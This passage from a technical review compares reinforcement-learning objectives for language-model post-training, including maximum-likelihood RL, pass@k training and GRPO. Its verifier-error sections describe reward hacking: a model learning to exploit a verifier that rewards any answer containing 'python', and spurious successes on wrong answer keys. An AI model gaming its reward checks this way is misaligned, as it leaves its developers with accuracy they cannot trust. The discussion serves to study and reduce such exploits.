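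Most of that progress came through shared parameters. Pass@1 rose from 44% to 77% on bugs the model never trained on, and from 44% to 74% on bugs it trained on. A prompt's weight therefore matters less for that prompt's own pass rate than for what the model learns from it and applies to other prompts.

FADE, an adaptive scheme with a moving focus, also adjusts the penalty on wrong answers. When the entropy of the model's outputs falls below a target, FADE increases this penalty by a factor of up to about 3.3, which pushes probability back towards tokens the model has stopped using. FADE led at every k on LiveCodeBench v6. On the older v5 set it was level with the weight 1 − p, and on AIME no method led consistently. Because FADE changes two things at once, its lead can't be attributed to the moving focus alone.

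### When there are no successes to weight

All these methods need an occasional correct rollout. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested training on maths problems that almost never yield one. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed each problem 128 times in a row, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. Ordinary training eventually produced a success on about 6% of them.

Training on pass@k did worse. As k increased, the model solved fewer of the hard problems within eight attempts, and its average reward fell. Qu and colleagues explain that pass@k can rise only if the pass rate on individual problems rises, so training has nothing to amplify when that rate is practically zero. They add that pass@k training gives some credit to wrong answers, which narrows the gap between right and wrong answers when right ones are scarce. Looser clipping and bonuses for randomness didn't help either, and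 both sharply increased the entropy of the model's outputs.

The experiments didn't test MaxRL. It would weight a lone success much more heavily than expected reward does, which might help on the few problems where a success turned up. On the others, it would skip every group, as the other methods here do, because none contains a success.

A second experiment in the same paper supports one part of the case for likelihood. Qu and colleagues mixed 256 of the hard problems with 256 easier ones that the model solved about 30% of the time. They computed the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, so the objective was expected reward. Compared with training on the hard problems alone, the model improved on them faster at first but levelled off lower. Adding still easier problems, with a success rate of about 60%, left even more of the hard ones unsolved. The experiment shows, in a real language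 model, the interference that Schaul and colleagues described.

A hint did help. The paper's method, POPE, adds the opening of a human-written solution to some copies of each hard problem, so that the model gets some successes to learn from. What the model learned then carried over to the same problems without the hint.

### Differences that the objective does not explain

Except in the ImageNet runs, the MaxRL experiments used the same learning rate and other settings for every method. MaxRL's gradients had larger norms than GRPO's throughout the Qwen3 runs. Zheng's warning about comparing objectives at a single learning rate therefore applies to most of the evidence for MaxRL. If the language-model runs used Adam, as is usual, Adam would have cancelled most of a constant difference in gradient scale, but not a difference that changed from batch to batch.

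The larger steps that come from MaxRL's longer gradients are a more plausible explanation for its results on ImageNet than on GSM8K. On GSM8K, MaxRL was slower than the other methods at first, whereas larger steps in the same direction would be expected to make it faster. The spread of its pass rates also differed in kind from GRPO's and RLOO's, which a change of learning rate alone would not obviously produce.

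All the runs in the MaxRL paper learned from fresh samples, with one update per batch, as the formulas for prompt weights assume. Meta's bug-fixing runs also learned from older samples, but MaxRL kept most of the benefit of repeated attempts, so that benefit doesn't seem to depend on perfectly fresh data.

Chance is harder to rule out. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* does not report how many training runs were repeated with different random seeds. Meta's error bars come from resampling the answers of a finished model, so they leave out the variation between training runs. The 30-point gaps in coverage on the mazes and GSM8K are probably too large to be due to chance, particularly since they recur across two very different tasks. A lead of one AIME problem, or of 0.03 in a fitted exponent, could easily be due to chance.

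The advantage also shrinks as the settings become more realistic. It is tens of points for models with 3 million and 360 million parameters, and smaller but still consistent at 1.7 and 4 billion. At 35 billion, with groups of 8, MaxRL kept slightly more of the benefit of repeated attempts than expected reward did. As the models get larger, however, the number of rollouts per prompt also falls from 128 to 16 to 8, which brings MaxRL's weights closer to those of expected reward, and the number of passes through the data falls from 50 to about 5 between GSM8K and the Qwen3 runs. Training a large model with 128 rollouts per prompt would show whether the advantage shrinks with model size or only with the number of rollouts.

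## When extra weight on hard prompts does harm

An objective that lowers the average pass rate to improve results on rarely solved prompts makes the model worse for users who get one answer per question, however well the model does over many attempts.

Suppose a model has to divide its capacity between two prompts. If the first gets a share a, the model's pass rate on it is a. The second prompt gains less from capacity, with a pass rate of 0.2(1 − a). The average pass rate is 0.1 + 0.4a, which is highest when the first prompt gets all the capacity. The log-likelihood depends on log a + log(1 − a), which is highest at an even split.

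| Objective | Best a | Mean pass@1 | Mean pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Truncated, T = 16 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Pass@16 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.96 |

Training on expected reward gives a better model than training on maximum likelihood when the model gets one or two attempts, but a worse one when it gets three or more. With 16 attempts, a model trained on pass@16 does better than either.

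The factor 0.2 doesn't affect which split maximizes likelihood, because inside a logarithm it only adds a constant. If the second prompt's pass rate were 0.001(1 − a), maximizing likelihood would still split the capacity evenly. Compared with giving all the capacity to the first prompt, the even split would lower mean pass@1 from 0.50 to 0.25 and raise mean pass@16 only from 0.50 to 0.504. The truncated objective avoids this mistake at T = 16. Its weight never exceeds 16, which is too little to make up for a factor of 0.001, so maximizing it gives all the capacity to the first prompt.

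Liu proves a general version of this trade-off for a model that mixes strategies, each of which solves each prompt with some probability. If every strategy is the only one that can solve some set of prompts, any change that raises the average pass rate must lower the pass rate of at least one prompt. More generally, raising one prompt's pass rate without lowering another's is impossible exactly when the prompts can be given positive weights that make the weighted sum of solve probabilities the same for every strategy. In the example, these weights are 1 and 5. Maximum likelihood settles where its own weights, the reciprocals of the pass rates, are in the same ratio, at 1/0.5 = 2 and 1/0.1 = 10.

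This condition is hard to meet. In one of Liu's examples, each of three strategies is best on a different prompt, but one is nearly as good as the other two on their prompts. Moving probability to that strategy raises the pass rate on two prompts and lowers it on none.

Where the trade-off exists, a developer can choose a point between the extremes. Liu proposes maximising pass@1 subject to a minimum pass rate on each prompt. If neither pass rate may fall by more than half from its value at the even split under maximum likelihood, the developer can raise a to 0.75, which gives a pass@1 of 0.40 and a pass@16 of 0.78.

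### Prompts that pull against each other

On any single prompt, expected reward, likelihood and pass@k all move the parameters in the same direction. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* explains how their averages over prompts can still conflict. Let g be the average of ∇p over prompts, which is the direction that raises pass@1 fastest. Each prompt has an agreement score A = ∇p · g, which is negative if improving that prompt tends to lower the average pass rate. A small step along the weighted gradient E[w∇p] changes pass@1 in proportion to

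E[wA] = E[w] |g|² + cov(w, A).

The first term is never negative, so pass@1 falls only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh it. This requires the heavily weighted prompts to be the ones that conflict with the rest. If no prompt has a negative score, a small step cannot lower pass@1, whatever positive weights are used. The paper applies this to pass@k, but the algebra holds for any prompt weight, including 1/p.

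The paper's toy case has two prompts that look almost identical to the model but need opposite answers. The model solves one 86% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The paper uses pass@10 weights, and the table also includes the weights of GRPO and likelihood. The cosine compares the direction of each gradient with that of the pass@1 gradient, from 1 (the same direction) to −1 (the opposite direction).

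| Objective | Weight, easy prompt | Weight, hard prompt | Cosine with pass@1 gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.9 | 3.3 | 0.94 |
| Likelihood | 1.2 | 10 | −0.75 |
| Pass@10 | 0.0000002 | 3.9 | −0.77 |

One step of pass@10 training raised pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 but lowered pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46. The likelihood gradient conflicts with the pass@1 gradient almost as strongly here. However, seven copies of the easy prompt for every hard one are enough to remove that conflict, while the pass@10 gradient would require about 12 million.

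A finite group of rollouts also limits the conflict. With N rollouts, MaxRL's weights lie between 1 and N − 1, so a small step can't lower pass@1 unless the negative agreement scores exceed, in total size, 1/(N − 1) of the sum of the positive ones. Pass@k training has no such limit, because its weight on easy prompts falls towards zero.

The paper then measured gradients on MATH problems for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, keeping only very easy and very hard problems. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this left 627 problems with pass rates above 85% and 29 with pass rates below 5%. The average agreement score was 0.030 with equal weights and −0.274 with pass@k weights. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same change in weights lowered the score from 0.0028 to −0.0011.

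If the hard problems within each set have similar scores, these averages give a rough estimate of how maximum likelihood would affect pass@1. On the Qwen set, weights of 1/p would make the hard problems outweigh the easy ones about five to one, so maximum likelihood would also lower pass@1. On the Llama set, it would lower pass@1 only if the hard problems' pass rates were typically below about 6%. Both sets leave out problems of medium difficulty, which makes a conflict more likely than on an ordinary training set.

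In five independent full training runs without such a filter, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct trained on pass@8 for 500 steps. Its pass@8 on MATH-500 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while its pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients was slightly positive at the start and fell to −0.25 by the end, as the theory predicts. The model was already good at these problems, and a problem with a 70% pass rate gets a weight of only 0.002 under pass@8.

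### Losses at pass@1, and when they disappear

Walder and Karkhanis had already found this kind of loss when they trained models with k = 1 (expected reward) and with larger k. The table gives their averages over three runs, in per cent.

| Model and task | Pass@1, trained with k = 1 | Pass@1, trained with k = 8 | Pass@16, trained with k = 1 | Pass@16, trained with k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, maths | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
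| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, code | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |

In all four cases, pass@1 fell steadily as the training k rose from 1 to 8. The smaller differences may be unreliable, because the reported curves are irregular. On an exact pass@k curve, each attempt adds less than the one before it, but for the Llama model trained on code with k = 1, the second attempt adds 0.07 points and the next two together add 1.77.

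The loss can be avoided. Walder and Karkhanis also trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1, and the model matched ordinary training at pass@1 and beat it at every larger k they tested. On a set of visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, where ordinary training had stalled, training with k = 8 raised pass@1 from 2.0% to 26.7% for Gemma and from 3.3% to 29.7% for Llama. Extra weight on hard prompts evidently lowers single-attempt accuracy when the model can already learn from easier prompts, but can raise it when there is little else to learn from.

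These losses come from pass@k training, so they are only indirect evidence against maximum likelihood, which always gives easy prompts a weight of at least 1. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that MaxRL usually matched or beat competing methods at pass@1, though the theory doesn't guarantee this on other mixtures of prompts.

### False successes on hard prompts

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers does the most damage where right answers are rare. Let f be the share of wrong answers it accepts and h the share of right answers it rejects, and suppose that it makes these errors at random. The pass rate that training observes is then f + Jp, where J = 1 − f − h. The two objectives follow these gradients:

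expected reward: J ∇p

log-likelihood: J ∇p / (f + Jp) = ∇p / (p + f/J)

Verifier errors shrink the expected-reward gradient but don't change its direction. If the verifier's only errors are rejections of right answers, f is zero and the likelihood gradient is unchanged, even if the rejection rate varies from prompt to prompt. If the verifier also accepts wrong answers, the term f/J limits the weight of hard prompts. With both error rates at 10%, a prompt with a 1% pass rate gets 4.6 times the weight of one with a 50% pass rate, compared with 50 times when there are no errors.

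The type of verifier therefore matters a lot. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. Rule-based maths checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. On MATH-500, one such checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which does almost no harm to maximum likelihood training. A language model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on the same problems.

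The formulas describe averages, and individual updates can be much worse. With 10% error rates and a true pass rate of 1%, about 92% of the rollouts marked correct are wrong. Their effects nearly cancel over many samples, but in a single group of 16, MaxRL gives a lone success an advantage of 15, compared with 0.94 when the algorithm only subtracts the mean. If that success is actually a wrong answer, the update moves the model a long way towards it.

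In a 2026 Stanford course project, *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, Budianu and Bejar trained a model with half a billion parameters to combine given numbers into a target number, and flipped 10% of the verifier's marks at random during training. Pass@1 fell from 51.3% to 29.8%, but pass@32 fell only from 78.0% to 74.0%.

They conclude that noise disrupts the model's preferred answer more than its underlying ability. That may be right, but pass@32 would also miss a lot of real damage, because it hardly changes when a prompt's pass rate drops from 60% to 30%.

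In a replay of recorded rollouts with 10% of the marks flipped, 31% of MaxRL's gradient weight went to wrong answers marked correct, and about 80% of the prompts with no correct rollout gained at least one such answer. In a toy problem, the same noise lowered RLOO's pass@1 from 0.89 to 0.83 and MaxRL's from 0.67 to 0.46, although MaxRL was already well behind without noise. Each language-model result comes from a single run, and the noisy runs on real Countdown problems did not include RLOO.

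Only one of the remedies tested improved both pass@1 and pass@32, to 41.9% and 76.0%. Early in training, it shrank the updates from groups with few successes, then gradually restored them. At first, a group with one success counted for 1/256 of its normal weight, which is less than expected reward would give it. The most reliable fix for MaxRL was therefore to reverse its weighting until the model improved.

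Another remedy is to count a rollout as correct only if a second judge agrees. A real language-model judge wrongly accepted about a quarter of the bad answers, but requiring its agreement still cut the share of gradient weight on false successes from 31% to 12%. The benefit disappears if both judges make the same mistakes.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Random errors are the milder kind, and policies trained by more common methods often tolerate them well. Gupta and Joshi cite a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for code, but its controlled experiments leave out persistent blind spots in the verifier, which a model can learn to exploit.

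A verifier's blind spots can ruin a training run. In one controlled study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and pass@1 on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The model did not exploit a trigger word that worked only half the time.

Maximum likelihood should make such exploits spread faster, because it speeds up learning from any rare success, real or not. Budianu and Bejar tested only random errors, so this remains a prediction.

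Semantic parsing had the same problem with *spurious programs*, which produce the right result for the wrong reason. Guu and colleagues found an average of at least 1,600 programs per example that led to the right final state, and almost none of them captured the meaning of the instructions. If a spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, it gets about 99% of the gradient under both expected reward and likelihood. Likelihood also scales up the whole update on examples where success is rare, including the spurious program's share.

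Their remedy raises each successful program's share of the credit for an example to a power β, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. At β = 1 this is ordinary likelihood, and at β = 0 all successful programs count equally. They combined it with a search that picks some candidates at random, so that it isn't limited to programs the model already gives high probability. Going from β = 1 to β = 0 raised accuracy from 33.5% to 42.4% in the Scene domain but lowered it from 34.3% to 23.5% in Tangrams.

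Guu and colleagues also note that spurious programs for different examples often have nothing in common, so their gradients may cancel, while correct programs push the model in a consistent direction. This cancellation does not protect against an exploit such as a magic word, because the exploit works on every prompt.

### Wrong answer keys and noisy gradients

Some prompts stay hard because their reference answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query problems. A capable model rarely gives the same wrong answer as the reference, so maximum likelihood gives these prompts the most weight.

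Prompts with wrong answer keys make up a larger share of the update as the model gets better at the rest. Suppose 2% of prompts have wrong keys and the model passes them 1% of the time, while it solves the others 90% of the time. If the contrast between successful and failed rollouts is equally large on all prompts, the mislabeled prompts supply 0.2% of the total update under expected reward and 17% under exact likelihood. With 16 rollouts per prompt, their share under MaxRL is 2.7%, because most groups on these prompts contain no success. Larger groups bring MaxRL closer to likelihood, so here they increase that share.

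Truly unsolvable prompts do less harm if the verifier accepts nothing wrong, because MaxRL skips them, though they still use up rollouts.

Extra weight on hard prompts increases gradient noise even with a perfect verifier. When a prompt's pass rate is far below 1/N, where N is the number of rollouts per prompt, MaxRL's update after a lone success is N times as long as REINFORCE's, before any baseline. Its variance is therefore N² times as large, or 256 times with 16 rollouts. The signal from that prompt is also N times as large, so the prompt's own signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change. In a mixed batch, however, noise from the hardest prompts can obscure a clear signal from the others.

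Larger groups help with this problem, because more of the updates from hard prompts are then based on several successes. Capping the weights takes less compute. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026), which scales advantages to suit a budget of several attempts, caps the scaling factor because very hard examples occasionally made it too large. Weights between those of expected reward and likelihood, such as Zheng's power family or FADE's adaptive scheme, also reduce the noise without weighting all prompts equally.

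### Exact likelihood can also reduce coverage

The objections so far mostly concern accuracy with one attempt, but likelihood can also hurt a model that gets many. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems from MATH to give the answer directly, with no written reasoning. Training minimised cross-entropy on the correct answer. Apart from equivalent ways of writing an answer, this is the exact log-likelihood objective, with no sampling and no truncation. These are the results on 500 test problems:

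| Passes through the data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

People usually blame reinforcement learning for this pattern, in which pass@1 rises while coverage falls. Chen and colleagues trace it to overconfidence. The model put more and more probability on its most likely answer to each test problem, and that answer was usually wrong, so extra attempts tended to repeat the same mistake.

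Minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to maximising pass@1 on the training set only when there is a single problem. Across many problems, it maximises the average logarithm of pass@1, which penalises confident errors severely, but only on the training problems. Once the model has learned the training answers, the objective no longer penalises confidence on them, and that confidence carries over to new problems where the model doesn't know the answer.

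Even without overfitting, the best policy for many attempts is less confident than the policy that maximizes likelihood. Suppose a model can't distinguish among prompts that each have one of two answers, and the first answer is correct for 70% of them. Pass@1 is highest, at 70%, when the model always gives the first answer. Likelihood is highest when it gives that answer 70% of the time, which lowers pass@1 to 58%. Pass@16 is highest when it gives that answer about 51% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove bounds in which the best level of confidence also falls as the number of attempts grows.

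In this experiment, likelihood put too much weight on easy prompts rather than hard ones, which caused part of the damage. Early in the first pass, gradients from prompts of every difficulty improved coverage on the test set, but near the end, gradients from the easiest prompts reduced it. Chen and colleagues therefore maximise the logarithm of pass@N instead of the logarithm of p. This gives hard prompts nearly the same weight as likelihood does, but the weight falls towards zero once the pass rate is well above 1/N.

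No single N was best for every number of attempts, and training with a large N lowered pass@1. The problem was also milder when the model learned to write out its reasoning. After five epochs of cross-entropy training on worked solutions, coverage had barely fallen from its peak. Pass@1 was 9.9% and pass@64 was 60.9%, compared with 7.8% and 64.3% for the modified objective.

MaxRL may avoid some of this overconfidence because it can't learn an answer that the model never produces. Supervised training supplies the right answer even when the model can't derive it, and the 1/p weight then strongly encourages memorisation. With a finite number of rollouts, MaxRL usually skips such a prompt. That would help explain why its coverage held up much better over fifty passes through GSM8K, although the two experiments also differ in their models, tasks and use of written reasoning.
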